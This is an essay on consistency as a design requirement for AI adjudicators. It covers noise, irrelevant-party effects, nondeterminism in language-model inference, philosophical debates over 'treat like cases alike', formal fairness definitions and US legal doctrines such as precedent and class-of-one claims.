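# Treating like cases alike as a design requirement for AI adjudicators

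## What an AI adjudicator is and what consistency asks of it

Adjudication means deciding a claim by applying a rule to the facts of a case. Judges do this when they award damages, teachers when they grade essays against a marking scheme, and moderators when they decide whether a post breaks a platform's rules. All of them have long been expected to treat like cases alike. If two cases differ only in who the parties are, and the rule does not depend on who they are, the result should be the same. Lawyers have built doctrines around this requirement, and researchers have spent decades testing whether human judges meet it. Companies and public bodies now hand some of these decisions to artificial intelligence, so engineers have to design for consistency and auditors have to check for it.

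An *AI adjudicator* is an AI system whose output decides a grade, a moderation action or a dispute, or whose output people routinely adopt as the decision. The definition covers routine adoption because a system that only drafts rulings is deciding in practice if the person who signs them hardly ever changes one. Much court software falls outside the definition. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025), a survey of AI in the courts of Brazil, China and the United States, separates core judicial functions from court management and dealings with the public. Only systems used for the core functions can be adjudicators, and not all of them are, since a tool that finds earlier rulings or summarizes a file informs the decision without making it.

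### Who decides in three current systems

Texas uses an AI adjudicator to score written answers on STAAR, the state's standardized tests. An automated engine gives the first score, and the Texas Education Agency then sends at least 25 percent of the answers to human scorers. These include answers for which the engine's confidence measure is low, according to the agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*. For the rest, up to three quarters of the total, the engine's score is final unless someone requests a rescore, which is always done by a human. Menchaca (2026), in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*, reported 64,489 such requests on reading exams in spring 2026, after which the state raised more than 13,300 scores. Computers had assigned 58 percent of the scores that went up, and humans 42 percent. That split is poor evidence of which grader is more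 accurate, because schools choose which answers to contest and human scorers get the answers the engine handles worst.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses AI adjudicators for content moderation. By June 2026, large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, had replaced human reviewers for about half of its review requests. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026) reports that the company wants to automate 90% or more in some categories of violation by the end of the year. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says that people make the final decision on appeals when the company disables an account, but *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only way to appeal a wrongful ban is often more AI. Both could be true if an automated step disposes of most appeals before a person sees them.

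The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* drafts awards in documents-only construction cases. A human arbitrator reviews, revises and issues each award, so the human formally decides every case. Whether the tool is an adjudicator in the sense above depends on how often the human departs from the draft. As of March 2026 there was no record of this because the tool had not yet produced its first award, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026).

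### Two buyers and one damaged laptop

Suppose an online shop lets an AI adjudicator decide refunds. Under the shop's rule, buyers get their money back if their laptop arrived damaged and they reported the damage within fourteen days. Two buyers, Anna and Tariq, submit the same photograph of a cracked screen, the same delivery note, and the same date of complaint. They differ only in their names, or in their histories (Tariq has returned three earlier purchases, Anna none), or in their manner (Anna is polite, Tariq is furious). None of these differences matters under the rule. A record of false claims would matter if the shop barred buyers who had one, but it has no such rule.

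The adjudicator can fail these buyers in three ways. It may refund Anna and refuse Tariq because of their names, histories or tone. This is an *irrelevant-party effect*, a change in the decision caused by a fact about a party that is irrelevant under the governing rule.

An AI adjudicator may also decide the same case differently each time. The shop runs Anna's file on Monday and gets a refund, then runs the same file on Tuesday and gets a refusal. *Noise* is unwanted variation between decisions on the same case, with no common direction. A system's *noise floor* is the rate at which its decisions differ when nothing in the case has changed. Researchers estimate it by repeating cases.

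If Anna gets a refund and Tariq is refused on the same file, Tariq can't tell whether an irrelevant-party effect or noise caused the difference. Suppose the system refunds this file 70% of the time, whoever sends it. Anna and Tariq will then get different answers in 42% of pairs (0.7 × 0.3, doubled because either of them can be the one refunded), even though their names have no influence. Now suppose the names do matter, and the system refunds Anna 75% of the time and Tariq 65%. They will get different answers in 42.5% of pairs, so anyone who counted only disagreements would miss the effect. But Anna will be the one refunded in about 62% of those split pairs, compared with half when the names had no influence.

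The drop from 75% to 65% is ten *percentage points*, or 13% relative to the original 75%. Researchers usually call a gap *statistically significant* if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than one time in twenty. This ten-point gap would not be significant with 100 decisions each for Anna and Tariq, but it easily would be with 1,000 each.

Comparing the two buyers can't detect the remaining failure, in which the system refuses them both every time although the rule entitles both to a refund. Swapping the names or running the file again doesn't change the result, so the system looks consistent even though it is wrong. Christodoulou and Wheadon (2026), who work on AI-assisted essay marking, make the same distinction in *The black box of AI assessment* between reliability, which is getting the same result each time a test is given, and validity, which is measuring what you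 meant to measure. In their example, different markers would agree on every score in a ten-word spelling test, but you would learn little from the scores about how well a child writes.

Language models tend to give essays higher marks than human markers do, according to Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026). If a model raised every student's mark by the same amount, comparing students with one another would never reveal the error, and some who should fail would pass. Such an error is *bias* in the statistical sense, error that leans in one direction across many decisions, and it can occur without favoring any party. Human reviewers are unlikely to all misread a rule in the same way, but a single model applies its misreading to every case it gets, so the errors grow with the number of cases. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation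 decisions, has voiced concern about systematic errors affecting millions of those decisions, according to OECD's *Meta Replaces Human Content Moderators with AI, Raising Rights Concerns* (2026).

A legal dispute can be entirely about which failure has occurred. During Brazil's 2026 presidential election, President Lula's campaign accused Meta of favoring the rival candidate, Flávio Bolsonaro. On October 15 the electoral court ordered Meta to treat both candidates equally or face a fine of 500,000 reais (about $98,000) a day, as Wallace reported. Meta denied unequal treatment and blamed technical errors. The electoral prosecutor's office replied that the errors varied by candidate. Meta was in effect claiming noise, or faults that could affect anyone, while the prosecutors were alleging an irrelevant-party effect. Settling which claim is right requires error rates on comparable posts from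 both campaigns, because no single restricted post can do so.

Pointing to the rulebook doesn't help much either. In November, Meta responded to other criticism by telling the *Guardian* that everyone on its platforms is "subject to the same set of rules" (quoted in Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Anna and Tariq were subject to the same rule throughout, and the shop could still fail in any of the three ways.

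### How a language model gets from a case to a decision

A large language model is a program that learns statistical patterns from a vast amount of text and then generates new text piece by piece. The *prompt* is everything the model receives for one decision. In the laptop case, the prompt contains the shop's rule, the instruction to decide, the evidence, and the buyer's message with a name at the bottom. Because the name is in the prompt along with the evidence, nothing in how the model works guarantees that only the relevant parts will affect the answer.

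Irrelevant text can change a model's verdict. Harvard Law School reported on experiments by Carissa Chen, a doctoral student in economics, who put 100 questions of legal interpretation to 16 commercial models in more than 800,000 queries. Telling a model that red is the best color in the world influenced its answer to whether a tomato is a vegetable. This complicates any test that swaps Anna's name for Tariq's, because a different verdict might reflect what the name suggests about the buyer, or only the change in wording. A tester therefore needs to know how much irrelevant edits change the verdict before attributing a difference to what the name suggests.

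The pieces of text are *tokens*, each a word or part of a word. For every token in its vocabulary the model computes a score, z, and a formula that *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) sets out converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The software then draws one token according to those probabilities (*sampling*), adds it to the text and repeats the process. T is the *temperature*, and a higher temperature spreads the probability more evenly across tokens. If a model is choosing between two tokens, "refund" with a score of 2 and "refuse" with a score of 1, it produces "refund" 88% of the time at temperature 0.5, 73% at 1 and 62% at 2. At temperature 0 the software skips the draw and always takes the token with the highest score. A *random seed* is the number that starts the software's random-number generator, so two runs with the same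 seed make the same sequence of draws.

Temperature 0 should therefore give the same output every time, but in practice it doesn't. In an experiment by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature 0 produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the cause to rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, adding 0.1 to an enormous number and then subtracting that number gives 0, but subtracting the enormous number from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. Anna's verdict can thus depend on how many other people were using the service at that moment,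 because the batch size slightly changes the scores. Fixing the seed doesn't help, because it fixes only the random draws and the probabilities still shift.

Engineers can remove this variation by switching off the flexible batching. Gond, Kamath and colleagues, who identify the same cause in *LLM-42*, note that this severely reduces how much work a server can do.

Most of the differences among the eighty texts could be matters of wording that leave the verdict unchanged. The evidence suggests that variation is most likely to affect the decision in close cases. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured token probabilities on several kinds of processor and found that they hardly vary from run to run when they are near 0 or 1, but vary significantly between 0.2 and 0.8. Rounding is therefore unlikely to change Anna's result if the rule and the photograph make "refund" nearly certain, but more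 likely to change it if the model is close to an even split.

A stable average can hide inconsistency in individual cases. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-5 write test cases for 43 software requirements three times, with identical instructions. The success rate was close to 96% in every run, but the number of valid test cases was the same in all three runs for only 33 of the 43 requirements. An operator who watched only the overall rate would miss this variation, which matters to a party whose case gets a single result.

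Users often cannot lower the temperature. They cannot set it for GPT-5, and Anthropic removed the setting from Claude Opus 4.7, according to OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. Many newer models also generate long reasoning before they answer, so an early difference between runs has more text in which to grow. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark for grammar and translation, cites work in which accuracy varied by a few points across repeated runs at fixed settings, most of all for reasoning models. No setting will bring the noise floor to zero for an adjudicator built on such a model, so it needs to be measured with repeated runs.

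The last thing that can change the answer is the *model version*. A deployed language model does not ordinarily "learn" from one response to the next, though Texas officials cite the absence of such learning to distinguish their scoring engine from generative AI. The model changes when its developer releases a new version or the operator alters a setting, and the change may be easy to overlook. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists several differences from Claude Opus 5 that appear without any change to a customer's code, including a lower default for "effort", the setting that governs how much reasoning the model generates. OpenAI gives some of its models dated names so that customers can keep using the exact version they tested, but it also announces shutdown dates, after which a model is no longer available. A consistency test therefore applies to one version with one set of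 settings, and someone has to repeat it when either changes.

None of this has a close parallel in a courtroom. A judge can't hear the same case a thousand times as if it were new each time, and no supplier replaces a judge overnight with one who has different defaults. Researchers designed their tests of judges around human limits and temptations. A language model lacks some of those limits, and it has weaknesses that no one thought to look for in a judge, such as sensitivity to a stray sentence about the color red. We therefore need to ask which of those tests are also valid for a machine.

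## What makes two cases alike

To test whether an adjudicator treats like cases alike, someone must first decide which cases are alike. The maxim "treat like cases alike" provides no criterion for doing so. Lawyers usually credit it to Aristotle, citing the fifth book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. In *Concept, Principle, and Norm*, a philosophical study of equality before the law, Thomsen doubts this attribution because Aristotle seems to be arguing there for giving people what they deserve.

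In *Justice and Morality*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1961) explained that "treat like cases alike" is "an empty form" until someone settles which resemblances matter, because any two people resemble each other in some ways and differ in others. A court does no injustice when it punishes a red-haired murderer like any other, but it would if it punished the insane like the sane. Hart compared justice to words such as "tall", which have a fixed meaning but a standard that shifts with the subject, so a tall child may be the same height as a short man.

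Hart thought that when someone applies a law, the law itself sets the standard for which cases are alike. The online shop's refund rule makes only the damage and the date of the complaint relevant, so Anna's and Tariq's cases are alike for its adjudicator. The law can't set the standard when people are criticizing it. In Hart's example, a law unjustly bars Black people from public parks, but officials could still administer it justly by punishing only people who had broken it, and only after a fair trial. The shop could likewise adopt a rule against refunds for buyers with foreign names. An adjudicator that applied this rule faithfully would pass every consistency test based on it.

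### Westen's argument that the maxim is empty

The legal scholar Peter Westen (1982), in *The Empty Idea of Equality*, went further than Hart and argued that once someone has supplied the standard, the maxim has no work left to do. Burton (1982), in *Comment on "Empty Ideas"*, laid out the argument in order to attack it. Its steps are these:

1. "Alike" can't mean alike in every respect. No two people are, so the maxim would apply to nobody.
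2. It can't mean alike in some respect either. Any two people are, so the maxim would require the same treatment for everyone.
3. It must therefore mean alike in the respects that morally matter. Nobody can observe this kind of likeness. It follows from a standard that prescribes a certain treatment for certain people.
4. Given such a standard, "treat likes alike" means that everyone for whom the standard prescribes a treatment should get it.
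5. But the standard already required that, so the maxim is circular. It tells us that people whom a rule requires us to treat alike are people whom we should, by that rule, treat alike.

On this view, Tariq's claim doesn't depend on Anna's case, and it would be just as good if he were the shop's only customer. His laptop arrived broken, he complained in time, and the rule entitles him to his money. Westen made the same point about torture, noting that you can tell whether someone has been tortured without knowing how anyone else was treated. He also thought that talk of equality does harm, because people forget that equality depends on a prior standard and let it distort their decisions.

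Chemerinsky (1983), in *In Defense of Equality*, replied that the argument that equality is empty proves only the obvious point that equality is insufficient by itself. Chemerinsky argued that we still need equality because no other concept shows that treating people differently matters at all. Westen (1983), in *The Meaning of Equality in Law, Science, Math, and Morals*, answered that the emptiness is part of what equality means.

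I think both can be right, because the maxim can be redundant in explaining what Tariq is owed and still be useful for finding mistakes. Suppose an auditor can't tell whether the photograph shows damage the rule covers. If the rule allows only one correct answer, and the system refunds Anna but refuses Tariq, the auditor knows one decision is wrong, though not which one.

 Researchers who test judges or AI systems lean on this constantly, since they seldom have an answer key.

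Burton argued that Westen's objection to equality also applies to the rules Westen wanted to keep. To apply a rule, someone has to choose it, interpret it, describe the facts, interpret that description and then match the two, and the wording of the rule dictates none of those choices. To decide whether hanging a governor in effigy is "speech", for example, a court has to judge whether it is more like criticizing the governor in public or more like killing someone. Burton concluded that if dependence on an outside standard makes equality empty, rules are empty too, and an argument that would discard both proves too much. The shop faces the same problem when a laptop arrives with a dead battery and someone must decide whether that is more like a cracked screen or a scuffed lid. Burton's reply is much weaker where the files match, because nobody needs an analogy to see that the same photograph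 shows the same crack.

Peters (1997), in *Equality Revisited*, agreed with Westen that the traditional maxim is a tautology, but found a version that isn't. It holds that one person's having received a certain treatment is in itself a reason to give the same treatment to another person in an identical situation. Under this version, if the shop refunded Anna by mistake, Tariq would have some claim to a refund that the rule doesn't give him. Peters rejected this version too, arguing that it either provides no independent reason or contradicts itself. Kent Greenawalt, another of Westen's critics, was more sympathetic. In a passage that Thomsen quotes, he held that such a principle, if it has force, reinforces or weighs against other reasons but need not override them.

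### Decisions that the reasons leave open

In *Should Like Cases Be Treated Alike?*, Marmor (2004) argues that the maxim matters only when the reasons that apply to two similar cases leave the decision partly open. If those reasons fully determine the result, they produce the same result in both cases without the maxim.

Sentencing is one of Marmor's examples. Suppose that any term from 8 to 12 years is a proportionate punishment for an armed robbery, and nothing favors one term in that range over another. One robber gets 10 years, and a second, whose crime was the same in every relevant way, gets 12. The second robber can't object that 12 years is too much, only that it is more than the first got. Courts also have more than one acceptable decision open to them when they choose between values that no common scale can rank, such as economic efficiency and environmental protection, or when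 they apply a vague word like "dishonest" to a borderline case.

The shop would be in this position if its rule promised "a fair partial refund" for scratches and anything from 20 to 30 percent were equally fair. If Anna gets 30 percent and Tariq gets 20, neither decision is wrong, so the auditor can't infer an error from the disagreement. Tariq can complain only that Anna got more. Many decisions in essay marking are like this, because a marking scheme seldom settles whether an essay deserves 14 points or 15.

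Marmor found two arguments for that complaint and thought neither decisive. The first is that uniform decisions help to dispel suspicion, since the robber sentenced to 12 years might reasonably wonder whether the judge was prejudiced. But published reasons and appeals may dispel it better, and a prejudiced judge can nearly always find some difference between two cases. The second is that uniform decisions are easier to predict, which is valuable for taxpayers, who plan around the law, but much less so for robbers. Requiring uniformity also prevents courts from trying different solutions and comparing the effects, or from responding to communities with different preferences.

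These drawbacks of consistency matter less for an AI adjudicator. Marmor's case for experiment depends on someone monitoring the results. When a model's partial refunds vary with server load, the variation isn't an experiment, and nobody benefits from Tariq losing ten percent of the price.

### Whether to repeat a mistake

A harder problem arises when the earlier decision was wrong. Strauss (2002) asks the general question in *Must Like Cases Be Treated Alike?* In *Foolish Consistency*, Peters (1996) had already answered no for cases where the earlier decision was a mistake. Peters argued that consistency has value only through its consequences, and that no court should do injustice for the sake of a *precedent*, an earlier decision that a later decider must follow or explain departing from. Following a wrong decision creates a second one, and then a line of them. A shop that gave its adjudicator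 old rulings to imitate could spread an error in this way.

Earlier decisions may also conflict. If the shop has refunded Anna and refused Carla on the same facts, it can't treat Tariq the same as both. Thomsen repairs the principle by making the reason for a treatment grow stronger with the share of like cases that received it. If seventy of a hundred like cases ended in refunds, the principle would then favor a refund for Tariq.

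Thomsen thinks even the repaired principle is false, because of a *levelling-down objection*. Philosophers developed this objection against the idea that equality is good in itself, since one way to make people equal is to make some worse off and nobody better off. The legal version concerns repeated wrongs. If the shop has wrongly refused ninety-nine buyers, that doesn't seem to be even a weak reason to refuse the hundredth.

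Thomsen discusses an opposing case from the philosopher Alfonso Ruiz Miguel. The law requires an office to issue certificates by the next day, but its staff usually hand them over within five minutes. One applicant argues fiercely with the official and has to come back the next day. He gets exactly what the law prescribes, yet the official seems to have wronged him. The furious Tariq would be in the same position if the shop refunded everyone else who complained late. The example is persuasive, but the reason may not be equality. The official delayed the certificate out of irritation, which is not a proper reason, and we could object to that even if there had been no other applicants that day.

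In *Precedent and Fairness*, Perry (2023) defends following precedent on a deliberately weak principle. If a court decided the first case *correctly*, fairness requires it to decide a like case the same way. The principle does not require courts to repeat mistakes, so the execution of one innocent person gives no reason to execute another. The argument then relies on the fact that a court that disagrees with an earlier decision may itself be mistaken.

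Let Pr_p be the probability that the earlier court was right and Pr_i the probability that the present court is. Let C be the value of a correct decision and F the extra value of a fair one. Departing from precedent can secure only C, while following it secures both C and F if the earlier court was right. The present court should therefore follow precedent when

Pr_p × (C + F) > Pr_i × C

If the two courts are equally likely to be right, the probabilities cancel and the condition becomes F > 0, so following precedent is better if fairness has any value. Perry applies this to two US Supreme Court cases on nearly identical abortion restrictions in Texas and Louisiana. Seven judges heard both cases, and the Court deliberated for seventeen weeks each time, so there was little reason to trust the later Court more than the earlier one. If the present court has a 60% chance of being right and the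 earlier court 40%, following precedent is still better if fairness is worth more than half as much as correctness.

A shop replacing its model can get some guidance from this argument. Suppose the old model is right in 90% of cases and the new one in 95%, and their errors are independent. When they disagree about a case with one right answer, the new model is right about 68% of the time. Following the old decision makes sense only if F is more than 1.1 times C, so fairness would have to matter more than getting the case right. If an auditor has shown that the old model misread the rule, Pr_p is zero for the decisions that rested on the misreading, and Perry's argument gives no reason to repeat them.

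Treating like cases alike assumes that the later case is like the earlier one. Schauer argues in *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike* that it rarely is. Courts seldom face a question identical to one they have answered before. They usually face one that is similar in some ways and different in others, and they decide to treat the differences as irrelevant. Deciders therefore ascribe this kind of likeness to cases rather than discover it in them. Justice Potter Stewart dissented when the US Supreme Court protected contraception in 1965, then accepted that decision as binding in 1973 and extended it to abortion. Contraception and abortion plainly differ, and Schauer reads Stewart as deeming them alike for the sake of precedent. He compares this to pass/fail grading, in which excellent and barely adequate work get the same result for institutional reasons.

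### Equality in the procedure

A consistency test for adjudicators needs to cover only how a decider applies a rule, not the rule's merits. Thomsen calls this equality *before* the law and distinguishes it from equality *in* the law. Apartheid-era South Africa violated equality in the law by writing racial distinctions into its statutes. A judge whose prejudice affects how they apply a neutral statute violates equality before the law.

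Two cases are alike in Thomsen's sense when the court is permitted to do the same things in both, even if the relevant facts differ. If one buyer's laptop has a cracked screen and another's has a broken hinge, but the shop owes both a refund, their cases are alike. A definition that required identical facts would class them as different, and anyone who also believed in treating different cases differently would have to give them different results.

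Two *treatments* are alike when the court does the same thing in both cases and can do it without distinguishing between them by a property they don't share. The second condition is needed because a court could otherwise describe unequal treatment as a single procedure. Suppose a court applies one rule to everybody, which adds 25 percent to the prison term of anyone with some property P. If P is premeditation, the cases are different and the longer terms may be right. If P is having certain parents, the cases are alike and the court is treating them differently, even though its procedure is uniform. "Refund polite buyers and refuse furious ones" is also a single policy, but the shop can't apply it without distinguishing Anna from Tariq by their manners, so it treats them unequally.

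### Invariance

The same requirement can take the form of an equation. Let x stand for the merits of a case, meaning every fact that the rule makes relevant, and let a stand for the facts about the party that the rule doesn't make relevant. If f is the function that turns a file into a decision, the adjudicator should satisfy

f(x, a) = f(x, a')

for every x and every pair of party facts a and a'. This property is *invariance*. In the refund case, x contains the photograph, the delivery note and the date of complaint, while a contains the name and the tone. Replacing "Anna" with "Tariq" must leave the decision unchanged.

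A language model may give different answers to the same file, so the equation has to hold between probabilities:

P(refund | x, a) = P(refund | x, a')

If Anna and Tariq make the same claim, a system that refunds Anna 75% of the time and Tariq 65% violates invariance, while one that refunds both 70% of the time satisfies it. Invariance therefore rules out differences caused by irrelevant facts about the parties, but it doesn't rule out random variation, so deciding every claim by coin toss would satisfy it.

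The equation must hold "for every x", not just on average. Suppose the system refunds Anna 80% of the time and Tariq 60% when the screen is cracked, but Anna 60% and Tariq 80% when the hinge is broken. The equation fails for both kinds of damage, but if they are equally common, each buyer's average is 70%, and a tester who compared only averages would miss the difference.

To use the formula, someone must assign each fact to x or to a, which requires Hart's missing standard. Names are easy to assign, but Tariq's three past refund claims are harder. The shop's rule doesn't mention them, which suggests that they belong in a. But the rule does require that the laptop *arrived* damaged, and the shop may argue that a buyer with many claims is more likely to have broken it himself. On that argument, the past claims are evidence about a condition that everyone accepts, so they belong in x.

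Suppose the claim is genuine with probability 98% for a buyer like Anna and 90% for a buyer like Tariq. If the shop pays whenever a claim is more likely true than false, it owes both of them a refund. Their cases are alike in Thomsen's sense, although the evidence differs. If the shop instead requires 95% certainty, it pays Anna and refuses Tariq. An auditor who put the record in *a* will report a violation, while one who put it in *x* will report a correct decision. More tests can't settle which auditor is right, because they agree about everything the system does.

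### Distances between cases

Invariance covers only pairs of files with identical merits. Most buyers' files differ in small ways, but requiring the same result whenever two cases are close enough would be too strong. If a scratch one millimeter longer never justifies a different decision, then a laptop with an invisible scratch and one with a ruined screen must get the same answer, because a chain of one-millimeter steps connects them. *Should Like Cases Be Decided Alike?* (Johnson and Jordan, 2025) formalizes the maxim and finds a similar problem. The maxim isn't vacuous, as its critics had charged, but it decides far more cases than we would want, often in ways that most philosophers and legal theorists would reject.

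Cynthia Dwork and co-authors, in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012), a paper in computer science, avoided the all-or-nothing choice by letting decisions differ to the degree that cases do. Their condition, *individual fairness*, is

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here x and y are two whole files, including the facts about the parties. M(x) is the set of probabilities that the system assigns to the possible decisions on file x. D measures how far apart two such sets are, and d measures how different the two cases are for the purpose at hand. When the only decisions are "refund" and "refuse", D can be the gap between the two refund probabilities. The scratches are no longer a problem, because if each extra millimeter adds 0.01 to d, the probability of a refund can rise from 0 to 1 over a hundred steps.

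The choice of d now determines whether the system counts as fair, without changing how it behaves. If the shop sets the distance between Anna's file and Tariq's at 0, their refund probabilities must be equal, and the condition reduces to invariance. If it decides that three past claims make the files different by 0.1, a system that refunds Anna 75% of the time and Tariq 65% is fair. If it sets the distance at 1, the system may always refund Anna and never refund Tariq.

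This is Westen's objection in mathematical form. The inequality expresses the maxim, and d is the outside standard that determines who is alike. Without d, the inequality forbids nothing, and choosing d settles most of the moral argument. Choosing d is also what Schauer means by ascribing likeness, since no measurement of the laptops will reveal the right d. Dwork and co-authors acknowledged this. They treated the distance as given, called for public discussion of it, and suggested that a regulator might impose one or a civil rights organization might propose one.

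The rule restricts the choice of d more than the word "distance" suggests. A complaint on day 14 earns a refund and one on day 15 doesn't, so d must be 1 between those two files. Between day 1 and day 14 it should be 0. If a designer measured distance in days, the probability of a refund would have to fall gradually around the deadline, and the system would misapply the rule to buyers on both sides of it.

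The inequality also captures only half of Hart's requirement to treat like cases alike *and different cases differently*. It limits how much decisions may differ but never requires them to differ, so an adjudicator that refuses everyone satisfies it for any d. Dwork and co-authors addressed this by having the system serve its operator's goals as well as it can within the limit. Even if Westen is right, the condition is useful because once the shop has written d down, anyone can look up how much weight d gives to past claims, dispute that number, and check the system against d.

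### Counterfactual fairness

A tester who changes only the name in Tariq's file assumes that the rest of the file would have been the same if he had belonged to a different group. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner et al., 2017) proposes a definition meant to work even when that assumption is false. In one of the paper's examples, an insurer charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers prefer them. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars but are no more aggressive than anyone else. The insurer therefore overcharges members of that group, even though it never looks at race.

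Their definition compares the decision a person gets with the one the same person would have got if some attribute A had been different, along with everything that A causes:

P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a') = y | X = x, A = a)

Ŷ is the decision, and y is any possible value of it. A←a' means that the analyst sets A to a' in a causal model, and X is everything else known about the person. Both sides are conditional on the same actual person, who has features x and attribute a. To compute the right-hand side, the analyst uses the file to infer what they can about the person's unobserved circumstances, changes A to a', and recalculates everything that depends on A. Scholars dispute whether this procedure makes sense when A is race or gender, but it is clear enough when A is a delivery district.

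Suppose the courier in Tariq's district breaks a quarter of the parcels and the courier in Anna's breaks one in twenty. Tariq has already made three claims for orders that arrived broken, and the adjudicator refuses anyone with three or more. He now claims for a laptop that cracked at the factory, so neither courier is to blame. If a tester changes his district but not his record, the adjudicator still refuses him, so it passes the test.

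The result is different under counterfactual fairness, which the adjudicator fails. Suppose the careless courier would break every parcel that the careful one would break. Each of Tariq's three broken parcels would then have had a one-in-five chance of breaking in Anna's district (5% divided by 25%), so the chance of all three breaking there would have been 1/125, or 0.8%. The adjudicator is certain to refuse Tariq as things are, but would almost never have refused him if he had lived in Anna's district. An adjudicator that ignored his record and looked only at the factory crack would pass. Kusner and co-authors proved that a decision is counterfactually fair if it depends only on things that the protected attribute, here the district, doesn't cause.

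The definition gives the wrong result if the courier cracked the new laptop as well. The laptop would probably have arrived intact in Anna's district, and the shop would have owed nothing. Refunding Tariq for real damage would then count as unfair, because the refund depends on where he lives. Kusner and co-authors discuss a variant for such cases, in which the analyst declares some causal paths legitimate and holds them fixed. The path from district through damage to refund is easy to accept, since the purpose of the rule is to pay for damage. The shop would have to justify the path through Tariq's record with the same argument it needed to include the record in x.

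## How law defines and polices inconsistency and partiality

A person treated worse than someone else in the same position can't win in court just by citing the maxim that like cases should be treated alike. They have to bring the complaint under a particular doctrine, and each doctrine has its own trigger, standard of proof and remedy. Several bind only governments, so Tariq couldn't use them against a private shop. Where that matters, suppose a state agency runs the refund scheme under the same rule.

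### Precedent and distinguishing

In common-law countries such as England and the United States, a court must follow a higher court that has already answered the same question of law. Only the *holding*, the reasoning the higher court needed to reach its result, binds later courts. Trial judges don't bind one another, so two of them can lawfully give opposite answers until a higher court settles the question.

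A party who wants to avoid a precedent must *distinguish* it by pointing to a difference between the cases that matters under the rule. In Balfour v. Balfour (1919), the English Court of Appeal refused to enforce a husband's promise to pay his wife £30 a month while they lived in different countries, because spouses on good terms don't normally intend their domestic arrangements to be contracts. In Merritt v. Merritt (1970), another husband relied on that decision to get out of a promise to give his wife their house. The court distinguished Balfour because the Merritts had already separated when they made their agreement. If a judge neither follows a binding precedent nor distinguishes it, the losing party can appeal, and the higher court can reverse the decision.

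An operator can impose a similar discipline on an AI adjudicator by supplying earlier rulings and requiring it to follow them or state how the new case differs. The model's stated reason may not be what changed its answer, but a tester can check by changing the facts and rerunning the case, which nobody can do with a judge. Suppose the system refuses Tariq a refund, and its stated reason is that his crack, unlike Anna's, runs through the hinge. The tester adds a photograph of a cracked hinge to Anna's file and runs it repeatedly. If she still gets her refund, the hinge doesn't explain Tariq's refusal.

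### Changing a practice openly

A US agency may abandon an earlier policy, but it must acknowledge the change. The leading case is the US Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.* (2009). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, had long tolerated isolated swear words. When the singer Bono swore once during a live awards show, FCC staff found no violation. In 2004 the full commission overruled the staff and declared the old interpretation "no longer good law". It imposed no penalty because the broadcaster had had no warning. The FCC later found two earlier Fox broadcasts indecent, again without imposing a fine.

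An appeals court held that the FCC hadn't adequately explained why its old reasons no longer applied. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four. An agency that changes course must show that it knows it is doing so and give good reasons for the new policy, but it needn't prove that they are better than the old ones. It must explain more fully if the new policy rests on facts that contradict its earlier findings, or if people have seriously relied on the old policy. When an agency falls short, a court can set its action aside as "arbitrary" or "capricious". Fox, the broadcaster in the case, eventually won in 2012, when the Court threw out the findings against it because it had no fair notice of the new policy when the shows aired.

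The Court restated these duties in April 2025, in a dispute over flavored e-cigarettes. Howe reported in *Court tosses out lower-court ruling against FDA in flavored vape dispute* that the Food and Drug Administration had told manufacturers their marketing plans would be "critical" and then didn't consider them. The agency argued that the plans would have made no difference, since it had refused other companies after reviewing similar plans. The justices sent that argument back to the appeals court.

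The duty to explain a departure carries over well to AI if it falls on the operator. An operator that replaces its model can run a stored set of past case files through both versions, publish the share of results that changed, and give reasons for the change. It also needs to run the old version twice. If 3% of results differ between versions, but 2% differ between two runs of the old one, the update may account for little of the difference.

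The Court treated the FCC's conscious change of policy as enough evidence that the agency believed the new policy was better. That part of the doctrine doesn't carry over when a supplier alters a default setting, because the supplier probably never thought about refunds. Somebody at the agency has to look at the changed results and decide to adopt them.

### The class of one

The US Constitution's Equal Protection Clause forbids a state to deny anyone "the equal protection of the laws". Most claims under it allege discrimination against a group, but a single person can also sue as a "class of one". Grace Olech did so in *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 2000. When she asked her village to connect her home to the water supply, it demanded the right to use a 33-foot-wide strip of her land, although it asked other owners for 15 feet. Olech suspected revenge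 for an earlier lawsuit she had won against the village.

The Court held that her claim could go ahead without proof of spite. A plaintiff must show that officials intentionally treated her differently from others in a similar situation, with no rational basis for the difference. If she succeeds, a federal statute, Section 1983, lets her obtain damages or a court order. Justice Stephen Breyer agreed with the result but relied on the alleged ill will, because without that requirement any faulty zoning decision might become a constitutional case.

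Eight years later the U.S. Supreme Court limited the doctrine in *Engquist v. Oregon Department of Agriculture* (2008). Anup Engquist, a food-standards specialist, had lost her job in a reorganization. A jury rejected her claims of discrimination by race, sex and national origin, but found that two colleagues had treated her differently for arbitrary, vindictive or malicious reasons. The Court ruled six to three that public employees can't bring class-of-one claims.

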